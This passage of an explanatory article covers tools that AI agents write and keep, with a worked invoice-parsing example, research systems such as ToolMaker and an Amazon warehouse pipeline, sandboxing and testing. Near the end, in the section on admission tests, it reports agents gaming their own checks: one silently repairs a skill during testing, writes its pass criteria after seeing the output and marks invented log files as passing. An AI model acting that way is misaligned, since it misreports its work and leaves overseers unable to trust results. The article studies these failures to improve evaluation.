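# Tools that AI agents write for themselves: making, storing, recording and governing generated programs

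## What a generated tool is and where the idea came from

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and decides what to do next. Many of its actions use tools, which are programs outside the model, such as a web search or a command that reads a file. People usually write these tools in advance, but since 2023 researchers and companies have also built agents that write a missing tool, run it and keep it for later tasks. Such a program is a generated tool. Keeping it raises questions that throwaway code does not, such as how to check that it works, how an agent can find it again and who is responsible when it fails.

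### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces output from input. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, handles everything else. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four conditions. It must run the loop of reasoning, action and observation, and give the model an interface to tools. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's context, which is the text the model can take in at one time. It must also have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model ignores its instructions.

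*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows such a loop repairing a program that fails a test. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the test and adds the output to the conversation. The model then requests the relevant source files, proposes an edit and requests another test run, until the test passes. At every turn the harness sends the model the whole conversation. Small changes to the harness can be expensive. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved did not significantly improve, but token use more than doubled in some cases (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers bill for).

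A tool call is the message in which the model names a tool and supplies its inputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, fixes the form of these messages so that a developer can connect a tool once and use it from many agents. In the current version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server lists its tools on request. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs, and may have a schema of the outputs. One example tool in the specification takes a location and returns the temperature, humidity and a description of the weather. MCP is now very common, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits.

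When a model uses code as an action, it writes a short program that calls several tools, repeats steps in a loop and holds intermediate results in variables, instead of requesting one tool at a time. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, and returns the output. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared code with ordinary tool calls on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with code and 54% with the next best format. Those models are long out of date, but code still has an advantage. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three recent open-weight models on 119 tasks and found that code used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than plain MCP calls. Success rates rose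 by 13 and 19 percentage points for two of the models and by 2.5 points for the third, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Most code of this kind is lost when the task ends. One format for keeping know-how is the skill, which is a folder of files. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads skills in stages. At the start it reads only their names and descriptions, about 100 tokens per skill. It reads a skill's full instructions when a task fits the description, and opens the other files only when it needs them.

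### An invented example: parse_invoice

Imagine a small firm that buys from a few dozen suppliers. At the end of the month the bookkeeper gives the firm's agent a folder of PDF invoices and asks it to enter them in the ledger. The harness offers tools that read a file, run Python code in a sandbox and add rows to the ledger, but nothing that turns an invoice into rows. The agent could read every invoice in its own context and type out the rows, which would cost tokens each time and invite copying errors. It writes a function instead:

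```
name:         parse_invoice
description:  Turns one supplier's invoice (PDF) into ledger rows.
input:        file_path
output:       rows   (for each line: supplier, invoice_number,
                      invoice_date, description, net, tax, currency)
              total  (the amount due that the invoice shows)
```

The function reads a file and returns data, and the existing ledger tool still enters the rows. The function appears to work on this month's invoices, and next month's will arrive in much the same layouts. The bookkeeper asks to keep the function rather than wait and pay for the agent to write it again.

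### Three conditions

A generated tool is a program that meets three conditions:

- A model wrote it.
- It has a stated interface: a name, a description, and declared inputs and outputs, so that a caller can use it without reading the code.
- It persists beyond the task that prompted it.

When the agent finishes the month's invoices, parse_invoice meets the first two conditions. It meets the third once the firm stores it somewhere accessible to later tasks.

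The first condition concerns a program's origin. If a programmer and a model wrote identical files, only the model's file would be a generated tool.

Rai's experiment suggests that a tool's interface matters. In one variant, where the tool descriptions no longer explained the shape of the data each tool returned, the success rates of two models fell by 23 and 40 points, to well below their rates with plain MCP calls. The strongest model's rate barely changed. Rai wrote the missing explanations by hand, so it remains unclear whether a model would describe its own tools equally well.

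The definition excludes several things that agents also produce or store. One is a script that the agent runs once and discards. Another is a stored plan, such as "read the invoice, find the total, check the tax", because a model must interpret each step before anything runs. A memory is also excluded. It holds a fact or an event, for instance that one supplier writes the month before the day. Whoever writes parse_invoice needs that fact, but it does nothing by itself. A purely textual skill is closer to a tool because it explains how to do a job, but the model must work through the explanation each time and can make a different mistake. A program gives the same output for the same input, provided that it does not depend on anything that changes, such as a web page or today's date.

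### The formal definition of a skill

Researchers have tried to define the wider class, skills, more exactly. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for agents, defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). In its notation, O is the set of observations an agent can receive, G the set of goals, H the history of observations and actions so far, A the set of basic actions and Σ the library of skills.

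- **C : O × G → {0, 1}** is the applicability condition. It takes an observation and a goal, and gives 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. For parse_invoice it should give 1 when the goal is to enter purchases and the file is an invoice.
- **π : O × H → A ∪ Σ** is the policy, the part that does the work. It takes the current observation and the history, and gives the next action or a call to another skill. Here it is the Python code.
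- **T : O × H × G → {0, 1}** is the termination condition, which determines whether the skill has finished, successfully or not.
- **R = (name, params, returns)** is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill needs all four parts by removing them one at a time. Without C, the skill cannot be matched to a situation. Without π, it is only a label. Without T, a caller does not know when to resume, and without R, no program can call the skill. C, π and T resemble the starting condition, policy and stopping condition of "options" in reinforcement learning, to which the definition adds an interface, R.

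The scheme is more elaborate than an ordinary function needs. T is almost trivial for parse_invoice, which ends when it returns a value or raises an error. C is rarely written as code. In a SKILL.md folder, it is a sentence or two of English, and whether the skill runs depends on how the model interprets that text. A vague description is therefore a fault in the skill, even if the code is perfect.

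Since π can be prose, code, a trained neural network or a mixture, the class is much wider than generated tools and includes skills that people write. The line between a skill and a tool is also less firm than the notation suggests. Jiang and colleagues reserve "tool" for a single operation with no decisions inside it, so parse_invoice, which has to choose between invoice layouts, would count as a skill. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a skill as S = (M, R, C), where M is a document of instructions, R now stands for supporting resources such as scripts, and C again covers when to use the skill. Under this definition, parse_invoice would be a supporting resource in a skill. Calling it a tool avoids the dispute and fits how other programs use it.

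### Borderline cases

If the agent had left parse_invoice.py in a temporary folder with no description, the file would not be a generated tool, even if it survived for months, because no later agent would know that it exists, what input it takes or what it returns. It would become one if someone added an interface and moved it to a place where the harness looks for tools, even if its logic stayed the same.

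A SKILL.md file without code is a valid skill under the format and both formal definitions, but it is not a generated tool because it contains no program. Testing it means testing the model that follows it. Even so, a two-page file explaining how to read invoices may serve the firm better than a poor program.

A wrapper is harder to classify because the difficult work happens elsewhere. If parse_invoice only sent the PDF to a commercial text-recognition service and renamed the fields that came back, it would still meet the three conditions. It would also be worth counting because it would determine which service receives the firm's invoices and would stop working if that service changed its interface. Jiang and colleagues likewise allow for skills that manage a single tool, with the settings, error handling and retries it needs. A wrapper that conventional software generates from a list of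 services falls outside the definition, since no model wrote it.

### From learned libraries to agents' toolboxes

Systems that built their own libraries of functions existed before language-model agents. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) took a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as lists before and after sorting, and searched for a program that produced the outputs from the inputs. It then searched the programs it had found for shared fragments, and added a fragment to the library as a new function if this reduced the total length of the library and the rewritten programs. It also trained a neural network to guide the next search.

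DreamCoder built a library of around 20 basic operations from 109 list-processing tasks. With this library, a program that sorts a list needed five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. The difference is so large because the difficulty of the search grows roughly as b^d, where d is the length of the program and b is the number of functions worth considering at each step. A library reduces d but increases b, because every new function is another candidate, and DreamCoder relied on a neural network to keep b down. Agents with large tool libraries also face the problem of too many candidates.

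In 2023 researchers applied the idea to language models. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing JavaScript programs. After each program ran in the game, GPT-4 used the error messages and the game's feedback to revise it. If a second instance of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the system stored the program in a skill library. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. For each new task, the system searched the library by the meaning of the programs' descriptions and gave GPT-4 the five closest matches.

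To test the library, the researchers put Voyager into a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it completed every task in every run, taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, the averages were 26 to 36, and it failed one task in one of three runs. AutoGPT, a different agent, solved none of the four tasks on its own but solved three with Voyager's library, though not in every run. These averages cover at most three runs, and in the original world the library made little difference to the simplest items. Minecraft is also a forgiving place to test the idea because the game shows at once whether a shovel exists, whereas an error in a ledger may stay hidden until an audit. Other 2023 papers, including *CREATOR* (Qian and Han, 2023) and *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), applied tool-making to mathematical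 and logical problems.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a version for business software in a post called *Code execution with MCP*. The post describes two problems. An agent with thousands of tools may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens of definitions before it reads a request. Intermediate results also pass through the model, so copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a customer database could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic proposed presenting each tool as a small file of code. The agent looks through the folders, reads the few files it needs, and writes a program that calls them. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reproduces the example, in which two calls move the transcript from one service to the other without passing it through the model. Willison also pointed out that Anthropic had released no implementation.

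The post also suggests that an agent can save a function that works, add a SKILL.md file, and so build up a toolbox over time. A function saved this way is a generated tool in the full sense. The post's most memorable figure, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%, comes from loading only the definitions that the task needs, not from saving functions. Anthropic gives it as an illustration and describes no measured workload. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from the same month, separates the effects better. Finding tools on demand cut token use by 85%. Keeping intermediate results out of the context cut the average on complex research tasks from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. An agent can get both savings, and those that Rai measured a year later, without keeping any of the code it writes.

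Saving a function can spare the agent from writing and correcting it again. Suppose that parse_invoice took 12,000 tokens to get right, and that its name and description add 100 tokens to the start of every session. Reusing it once saves as many tokens as its name and description add over 120 sessions that don't use it. For a monthly job, saving the function is worthwhile if it is correct.

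## How an agent writes and runs a tool on demand

Even a strong model may need several attempts to write a program like parse_invoice, because it cannot know in advance everything that the suppliers' files contain. Systems that make tools therefore let the model write code, run it, see what went wrong and try again. Most of them follow roughly this procedure:

```
solve(task, library):
    tool = find(library, task)
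    if no tool fits:
        spec  = state_interface(task)     # name, description, inputs, outputs
        cases = choose_examples(task)     # several, as varied as possible
        code  = write(spec, cases)
        repeat up to 5 times:
            reset(sandbox)
            outcome = run(code, cases, sandbox)
            if outcome looks right:
                tool = (spec, code)
                stop repeating
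            cause = diagnose(outcome, sandbox)
            code  = rewrite(code, cause)
    if there is still no tool:
        return solve_directly(task)
    return run(tool, task.input, sandbox)
```

### From a missing tool to a working one

The agent first has to notice that it lacks a tool. The bookkeeper's agent has so few tools that it can read all their descriptions, but with a large library, the descriptions have to be compared with the task automatically. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes Test-Time Tool Evolution, a system for scientific calculations. It splits a problem into steps and scores how closely the stored tools' descriptions match each step. If the best score for a step falls below a threshold, the model writes a new tool.

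Defining a tool's inputs and outputs before writing any code makes the remaining work easier. In parse_invoice, for example, defining the total as the amount due settles whether it includes tax. In 2023 Qian and Han gave ChatGPT problems from a set of 2,000 that existing software packages could not readily solve. Accuracy was 63.8% when the model designed its tools without a hint, 67.2% when a hint described what the tool should do, and 75.7% when the hint also described its inputs and outputs. The hints came from correct solutions, so an agent that writes its own specification cannot expect the full gain.

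The model then writes the code. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), a model explored its material and wrote a step-by-step plan before it wrote the function. The bookkeeper's agent opens three invoices from different suppliers, works out where the dates and amounts appear on each one, and writes a function that extracts the text, finds the table of items and converts the amounts to numbers.

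The first run fails because the sandbox has no library for reading PDFs, so the agent installs one. The second run stops at the amount "1.234,50" on a German supplier's invoice, which Python cannot convert to a number, so the agent adds a rule for decimal commas. The third run finishes without an error, but on one invoice the net amounts and the tax add up to more than the extracted total, because the function searched for "total" and matched "subtotal".

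That last mistake would not have produced an error message. The agent found it only because it compared the result with something else. ToolMaker, Wölflein and colleagues' system, has the model check whether the output is plausible for the task and whether the program printed any signs of trouble. The model has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it can miss a plausible mistake. For example, if parse_invoice read 4 May as 5 April, the rows would still look normal.

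Other systems could copy how ToolMaker handles failed runs. It leaves the sandbox untouched while the model looks for the cause, so the model can inspect half-finished files. It then resets the sandbox before the next attempt, so a new version of the tool can't succeed only because an old one left a file behind. The model carries forward a short summary of each failure instead of the full history.

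The early evidence on repair was mixed. Qian and Han found that letting the model correct its code after an error raised accuracy by about a tenth of its original value. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials, although at that stage the model could change only the calls in its tests, not the function. ToolMaker needed nine rounds of repair to build a tool that trains a classifier on images of tissue. During those rounds, the model found that it had to extract numerical features from the images before training the classifier.

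A function that works on three sample invoices may fail on any others. An early draft of parse_invoice might hard-code a supplier's name or look for the total at an exact position on the page. To generalise it, the agent has to replace such constants with values the function reads from the file. Weak models often fail at this. When GPT-3.5 made the tools in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, it failed all five attempts on three of the six kinds of task, mostly because its functions fitted only the sample problems. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four out of five attempts on the same tasks.

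The choice of examples matters too. One of ToolMaker's tools predicts which parts of a protein touch each other. It failed on a sequence with a symbol for a hidden position because the model had worked from a single example without that symbol. Wölflein and colleagues added the symbol to the example and ran ToolMaker again, and the new tool passed every test. The bookkeeper's agent should therefore pick three invoices that differ as much as possible, including a credit note if there is one.

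Once the function works, the harness runs it on the whole folder and the agent passes the rows to the ledger tool. If no version works, the agent can still read the invoices itself. Test-Time Tool Evolution similarly falls back on ordinary reasoning when a tool fails, and it leaves the failed tool out of its library. If parse_invoice is to be kept for next month, it needs stricter checks than a plausible result on this month's files.

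### What the sandbox isolates

The harness runs generated code before anyone has read it, so it needs to limit the damage a mistake can do. Many systems run the code in a container, a kind of sandbox that has its own file system and behaves much like a separate computer. ToolMaker controls such a container through a small server inside it.

A container's file system holds only what the harness puts there. For parse_invoice, that could be a read-only copy of the invoice folder and an empty folder for temporary files, so a bug that deletes or overwrites files cannot reach the originals. The harness can also block network access or allow only certain addresses. The agent needs a connection to install the PDF library, but the finished function does not. Running the function offline prevents a malicious library from sending the firm's invoices to an outsider.

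Limits on time and memory deal with more ordinary accidents. A function may loop forever on a damaged file, or try to load a huge scan into memory and slow down every other program on the machine. The harness stops any function that reaches a limit and reports an error to the model. Lu and colleagues ran all their generated code in a sandbox with time limits, but warn that autonomous systems in the real world will need stronger safety checks.

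A sandbox does not make a program's output correct. If parse_invoice swaps the net amount and the tax, it will still run safely inside the container, and the agent will then copy the wrong figures into the ledger outside it.

The sandbox also has to be reproducible, or a tool that works on one machine may fail on another. ToolMaker records every command that changes the environment and combines them into a script that rebuilds it. Setting up the environment is difficult. When Wölflein and colleagues gave OpenHands, a general coding agent, the same 15 tasks as ToolMaker, it failed to set up a working environment for 7 of them.

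### The first designs, from 2023

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* introduced a division of labour between two models. GPT-4, the stronger model, wrote a Python function from three solved examples and tested it on three more. It then packaged the function with examples of how to turn a question into a function call. GPT-3.5, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, used the package to answer new questions.

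GPT-3.5 scheduled meetings correctly 18.9% of the time by reasoning alone and every time with a tool written by GPT-4. GPT-4 without a tool was correct 55.6% of the time. On puzzles about the order of five objects, a GPT-4 tool raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below GPT-4's 88.8%. The tool can search all the possible orders, but the model must still translate the clues into inputs, and a mistake there makes the answer wrong. GPT-3.5 solved only 36.8% of the same puzzles when given GPT-4's written reasoning instead of a program.

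Qian and Han's CREATOR system separates the general method from its use on a particular problem. The model first writes a tool, such as a solver for three equations, without using the numbers in the question. It then decides how to call the tool, and the harness runs the two pieces of code together. This gave 59.7% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with 57.2% when the model wrote the tool and the call in one step, and 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program with the same chance to correct errors. The separation therefore contributed little, and the one-step version was slightly better on 2,000 new problems when the model had no hints.

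The separation did make tools easier to reuse. Qian and Han wrote 100 groups of three problems, with each group applying the same method to different situations. Accuracy was 63.0% when the model made a new tool for every problem, and 78.3% when it could apply a correct tool from one problem to the other two. Reuse improved results in 39 groups and worsened them in 2. The researchers transferred only correct tools, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent reuses a faulty one.

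### Converting existing software

Both of these designs write code from scratch, which suits small functions but not the specialised software that scientists use. ToolMaker starts from a research paper's public code. Given a short description of the task, a link to the code and one example of the inputs, it installs the software and writes a function that an agent can call.

Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, most of them medical, with 124 automatic checks that the model could not see while it worked. Twelve of ToolMaker's tools passed every check, compared with three for OpenHands. Each tool cost an average of $0.94 to make with ToolMaker and $0.15 with OpenHands. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and the researchers chose only software they had managed to install themselves.

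*ToolRosella* (2026) applied a similar method to 122 collections of scientific code from 35 fields. It converted 61.5% of them after repeated repair, producing 1,580 tools. An agent with these tools completed 84% of its test tasks. Starting from existing code would also make sense for the bookkeeper's agent, since open-source programs for reading invoices already handle many of the odd cases.

### Building a library while solving problems

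Two systems from early 2026 make tools while they answer questions and keep them for later ones. One of them, Test-Time Tool Evolution, begins with an empty library. After a new tool passes checks of its syntax, execution and scientific validity, the system breaks it into smaller functions and stores those that differ enough from what the library already contains. For example, a function that computes the pressure of a gas might yield a separate function for converting temperatures, which many other problems need.

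On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, Test-Time Tool Evolution answered 45% correctly. The best rival system reached 37%, and the same model writing a throwaway program for each problem reached 31%. Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their main results, so a current model would score far higher with or without a library. They also note that writing and checking tools makes the user wait longer and small models often fail to write valid code.

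*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, a system that builds tools separately from the main task. When the agent finds no suitable tool, it issues a build ticket, a short summary of the problem and what the tool must do. A separate loop uses the ticket to write the code and a test script together. The tool must pass the tests in a sandbox and then a review by a second model that specialises in code. The main agent receives only the finished tool, so failed drafts and error messages do not fill its context.

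Shen and colleagues added the parts of UCT one at a time and measured accuracy on 959 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, many with images. The model alone scored 60.2%. Adding the build loop without the reviewer raised accuracy to 69.1%, and adding the reviewer raised it to 77.3%. Periodically merging similar tools in the library and removing unreliable ones raised it to 83.2%. A simpler agent that wrote untested, single-use code scored 49.2%.

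The reviewer therefore contributed about as much as the build loop. However, Shen and colleagues had already filled the library by running the system on a large collection of other questions, so the scores combine the effects of those tools and any that the agent wrote during the test.

### Making tools during a task or beforehand

An agent that makes tools during a task can meet needs that nobody foresaw. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) takes this furthest. It starts with basic shell commands, and at every step of repairing software it can either run a command or write a script to use as a new tool. This suits work in which every problem is different, but the user has to wait while the agent experiments, and the agent often has only one example to learn from.

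If a task recurs, developers can have tools for it made in advance, which several recent papers call compiling. They can then use a stronger model, more examples and more tests, and have a person review the result. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) builds a library from practice questions without known answers, then freezes it before the agent is given the real ones. In *From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) find recurring sequences of small actions in records of past runs and turn each into a single tool.

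In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), a model reads records of an agent's successful runs and writes a workflow, a fixed graph of steps that calls a model only where necessary. The workflows solved all 30 test cases in a median of 0.6 seconds each. The agent solved 29 and took 46 seconds, at about 100 times the cost. The test cases had new databases, users and dates but familiar requests, so the experiment gives little evidence about new kinds of requests.

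A workflow can still use a model for some steps. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) distinguishes three levels. An agent that reasons through a task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a fixed procedure that consults a model at certain steps uses 1,000 to 5,000, and ordinary code uses none. The middle level might suit the small firm best. parse_invoice could handle the layouts it was written for and pass a handwritten invoice to the model.

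Compilers can also start from written instructions, though compiling can lose details. The system in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) compares the original instruction with the compiled version on representative cases before anyone uses the workflow. In one case it found that the compiled version had dropped a check on where a referral came from. Compilation typically took under 5 minutes and cost less than $3 on average.

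### Amazon's warehouse system

Amazon makes daily use of tools compiled from written instructions. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that responds to alarms at a warehouse's outbound dock, where machines sort packages and load them for delivery. A blocked conveyor can hold up the rest of the dock within minutes, and an expensive response to the wrong cause is hard to reverse.

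The agent follows a procedure written as a decision tree. The tree has 44 decision nodes, which test whether a condition is true, and 19 action nodes, with actions ranging from moving packages to another line to shutting down equipment. For example, before shutting down a robot with a faulty suction cup, the agent must confirm either that the remaining machines can handle the flow or that keeping the robot running is making things worse.

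In the original design, a main agent worked through the tree and passed each decision to a second agent as a question in plain English. The second agent wrote and ran code to query the warehouse's data, usually over 10 to 20 rounds, and answered in plain English. One alarm involves 3 to 10 decisions, and the hardest took more than 100 rounds. Most of this work was repetitive because the instructions and data systems stayed the same from one alarm to the next.

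Kujanpää and colleagues replaced the second agent's work with one generated tool per decision node. Each tool takes a warehouse, a time and some context, and returns true, false or "no data", with the figures behind the verdict. A pipeline builds the tools before the agent needs them:

1. A data-collecting agent works through three past cases, querying the live data systems, and the pipeline marks its answers right or wrong.
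2. A tool maker receives the written instruction for the node and a trace of the collector's work, including its code, the data that came back and the marks. It writes a candidate tool.
3. The pipeline runs the candidate on a set of cases with known answers, typically between 100 and 200.
4. If the candidate gets any wrong, a model called the reflector writes a short diagnosis and the tool maker rewrites the code. This happens up to three times, and the pipeline keeps the version with the most correct answers.

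Kujanpää and colleagues ran the pipeline repeatedly and tested each tool on a second, held-out set of cases. A tool passed only if it got every case right. The table gives the average percentage of tools that passed with each of four models as the tool maker.

| What the pipeline used | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
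| Procedure and trace | 84.9 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| Procedure and repair | 89.3 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| Procedure, trace and repair | 94.5 | 93.6 | 81.1 | 65.8 |

Amazon deployed a library that GLM-4.7 had made in a single run, in which 42 of the 44 tools passed a strict measure. GLM-4.7's failures occurred mainly at three nodes, where the faulty tools typically missed one to three of about 200 cases, which was accurate enough for Amazon to use them.

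### Why the live data helped

The written procedure omits much that a human operator would know or look up, such as the names of data fields, the treatment of missing values and whether a reading exactly at a threshold counts as crossing it. The trace supplies many of these facts. One tool, for example, should return true when there are no violations, but models kept adding a condition that required at least one violation. When the data collector made the same mistake and the pipeline marked it wrong, the tool maker dropped the condition. The tool maker also learned from the collector's code not to round a figure before comparing it with a threshold.

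In a further experiment with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, each part of the trace helped. The pass rate rose from 91.6% without a trace to 93.4% with only a description of the data, 93.3% with only the marked answers and 94.5% with the full trace. Qwen3 235B did slightly worse with a trace than with the written procedure alone. It made incorrect inferences about the data from the trace, which caused some of its tools to crash.

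More repair could not replace the trace for GLM-4.7. The pipeline reached 94.5% with a trace and 799,000 tokens, but only 87.0% without a trace, even with 982,000 tokens and three parallel lines of repair. Opus reached 94.3% by repair alone after ten rounds, so the trace mainly saved tokens for that model. A sufficiently strong model can apparently work out the missing facts from its own failures if it has enough marked cases.

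### Why unclear instructions became the limit

Four of the 44 nodes caused almost all the remaining errors. Three of them involved rare inputs, such as missing values or a negative number in a denominator. The procedure didn't cover these inputs, so the tool maker had no instructions for handling them. The cases used for repair didn't include them either, so the reflector received no failing case.

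The fourth node failed differently. Before the agent removes staff from a section, it must check that a conveyor belt is sufficiently empty, using an average over the five minutes before the latest reading. The instruction was ambiguous about this window. The first version of the tool was nearly right, but it excluded readings exactly at the start of the window, which caused six wrong answers. The repair loop did not fix this error. Two rounds later, it had replaced the five-minute average with a ten-minute one, which matched more of the known answers but contradicted the procedure.

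Kujanpää and colleagues then ran the pipeline with Opus on improved cases and instructions. Adding cases for the rare inputs raised the pass rate from 94.5% to 96.6%, and also clarifying the ambiguous instruction raised it to 99.9%. Amazon did not deploy these tools. The result suggests that, when the pass rate is already this high, the firm gains more from an hour of work on the instructions than from further rounds of repair. Only the people who wrote the procedure can decide what it should mean. The same applies to parse_invoice if the bookkeeper has never said whether to record an invoice before or after an early-payment discount.

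### Speed, errors and the need for known answers

With the tools in production, the median time to handle an alarm fell by 42%, and the agent produced 58% fewer tokens. Most of the reduction came from the second agent, which no longer had to write code for each query. Because the tools return short answers, the main agent could also call them itself. In a controlled comparison, removing the second agent cut the median time by a further 62%. Amazon does not disclose the actual times.

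Tools also lowered the error rate on 1,500 past alarms with known answers, from 2.8% to 1.8% when the agent ran on Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% when it ran on GLM-4.5-Air. Without tools, the GLM agent had sometimes used a similar but incorrect measurement, or reached the right conclusion and reported it wrongly. If a tool crashes, the agent goes back to writing code for that node. Kujanpää and colleagues trained it to do this by disabling tools at random. With every tool disabled, the Qwen agent was about as accurate as one that had never had tools.

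Amazon could presumably have had engineers adapt existing programs instead of generating tools. Kujanpää and colleagues had already written a program for each node, with the help of experts, to obtain thousands of known answers. Those programs ran on complete historical records and could not handle the gaps in live data. The researchers expect generated tools to be most useful later, when the data systems change and the pipeline can rewrite the tools. They have tried the pipeline in only one application, and they do not compare its cost with that of engineers doing the same job.

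A smaller organisation would not need thousands of answers. With five marked cases per node, Opus reached 91.8%, and the bookkeeper could type out the correct rows for five invoices in less than an hour. A version without any marked cases reached 91.6%. It had GLM-4.7 write ten candidates, took a majority vote on the right answers and used stronger models as judges.

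## Testing a program before it is kept

An admission test is the set of checks a generated program must pass before it enters the tool library. It must be stricter than the checks an agent makes during a task, because a stored tool runs on inputs that did not exist when the agent wrote it, often with nobody reading the code. One fault can therefore spoil months of results.

### Four properties of a tool worth keeping

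An admission test may check four properties, and passing on one says little about the others:

- **It solved this task.** The output was right for the job that prompted the tool.
- **It works on the intended class of inputs**, meaning everything that its description covers.
- **It handles bad input**, usually by stopping with a clear error.
- **It has no unwanted side effects**, such as changing files that it only needed to read.

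parse_invoice can have the first property and lack the rest. Suppose that it reads every date with the day first, and that one of the firm's suppliers is American. In the first month that supplier's invoice shows the date 06/06/2026, which means the same in both formats, so every row is correct. The next invoice shows 07/02/2026. The supplier means 2 July, but the function enters 7 February, in an earlier tax period. When somebody drops a delivery note into the folder, the function finds no total and returns 0 instead of an error. If the harness lets it write to the invoice folder, it also saves a converted copy of each scan there, and the next run enters the copies as new purchases.

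This function would pass a check on the original task, and some systems check little else. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that validates a new skill's format and then has the agent retry the task it failed. The system later deletes a skill if fewer than 5% of the tasks that used it succeed, which is a very low threshold.

### Tests written by the tool's own author

The easiest way to get further checks is to have the model that wrote the tool write them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, describes an agent that can write tests along with a skill's code. The system runs any tests in a sandbox and does not register the skill until they pass, though Lin and colleagues note that passing does not guarantee correctness. Such tests are good at catching crashes and typing errors but much less good at catching misunderstandings. If a model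 wrongly treats all dates as starting with the day, its test will also expect 07/02 to mean 7 February.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined whether models' tests expose fewer faults when written after the code. Five models each wrote ten solutions to problems from three programming benchmarks. Among the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers kept those that failed the fewest reference tests. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Both rates would be higher for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find.

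A test can even require a program to behave incorrectly. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version of a program and fails on the corrected one. They gave 11 models 318 methods from open-source Java projects with known bugs. One method should have treated two identical texts as equal, but returned false if the program stored them in different formats. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring it to return false. Across the experiment, models that read buggy code wrote more misguided tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug than models that read the corrected code.

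Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect by having the model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. Adding the description while leaving the code in view did not help much. For parse_invoice, the tests should therefore come from the bookkeeper's requirements, in a session without access to the function.

When a model writes its own tests, the expected answers seem to cause more trouble than the choice of inputs. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models passed tests they wrote entirely themselves up to 40% more often than the real tests. When the models chose only the inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, the gap was at most 5%. The models' own tests still caught some errors, so they are worth running.

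Agents can also discard or alter a good test after writing it. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* warns that discarding tests that fail on the current code can remove the ones that expose its defects. Changing a failing test to make it pass, instead of correcting the function, can also hide a defect.

An agent may also repair the tool during the test and then report a pass. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at the chip company NVIDIA. A skill lacked a configuration entry, and the agent testing it silently added the entry, reran the skill and scored it 100%. The agent had also written its pass criteria after seeing the corrected output. When a computing cluster was unreachable, agents invented log files and marked those as passing too.

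Anand and colleagues now have one agent run the skill and another grade it from the outputs and the transcript, without tools that could change either. The criteria are set before the run, and the skill fails any criterion it meets only after a repair. The researchers tested this on a skill whose instructions gave the wrong names for three commands. An ordinary evaluation passed the skill, but the new one recorded three initial errors and failed it on the criterion that the names must work unmodified. They report such cases individually and give no overall error rates.

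### What hidden tests reveal

Two benchmarks from early 2026 measure generated tools directly, instead of counting only how many tasks an agent completes. They use hidden tests, which the model cannot access while it writes the tool.

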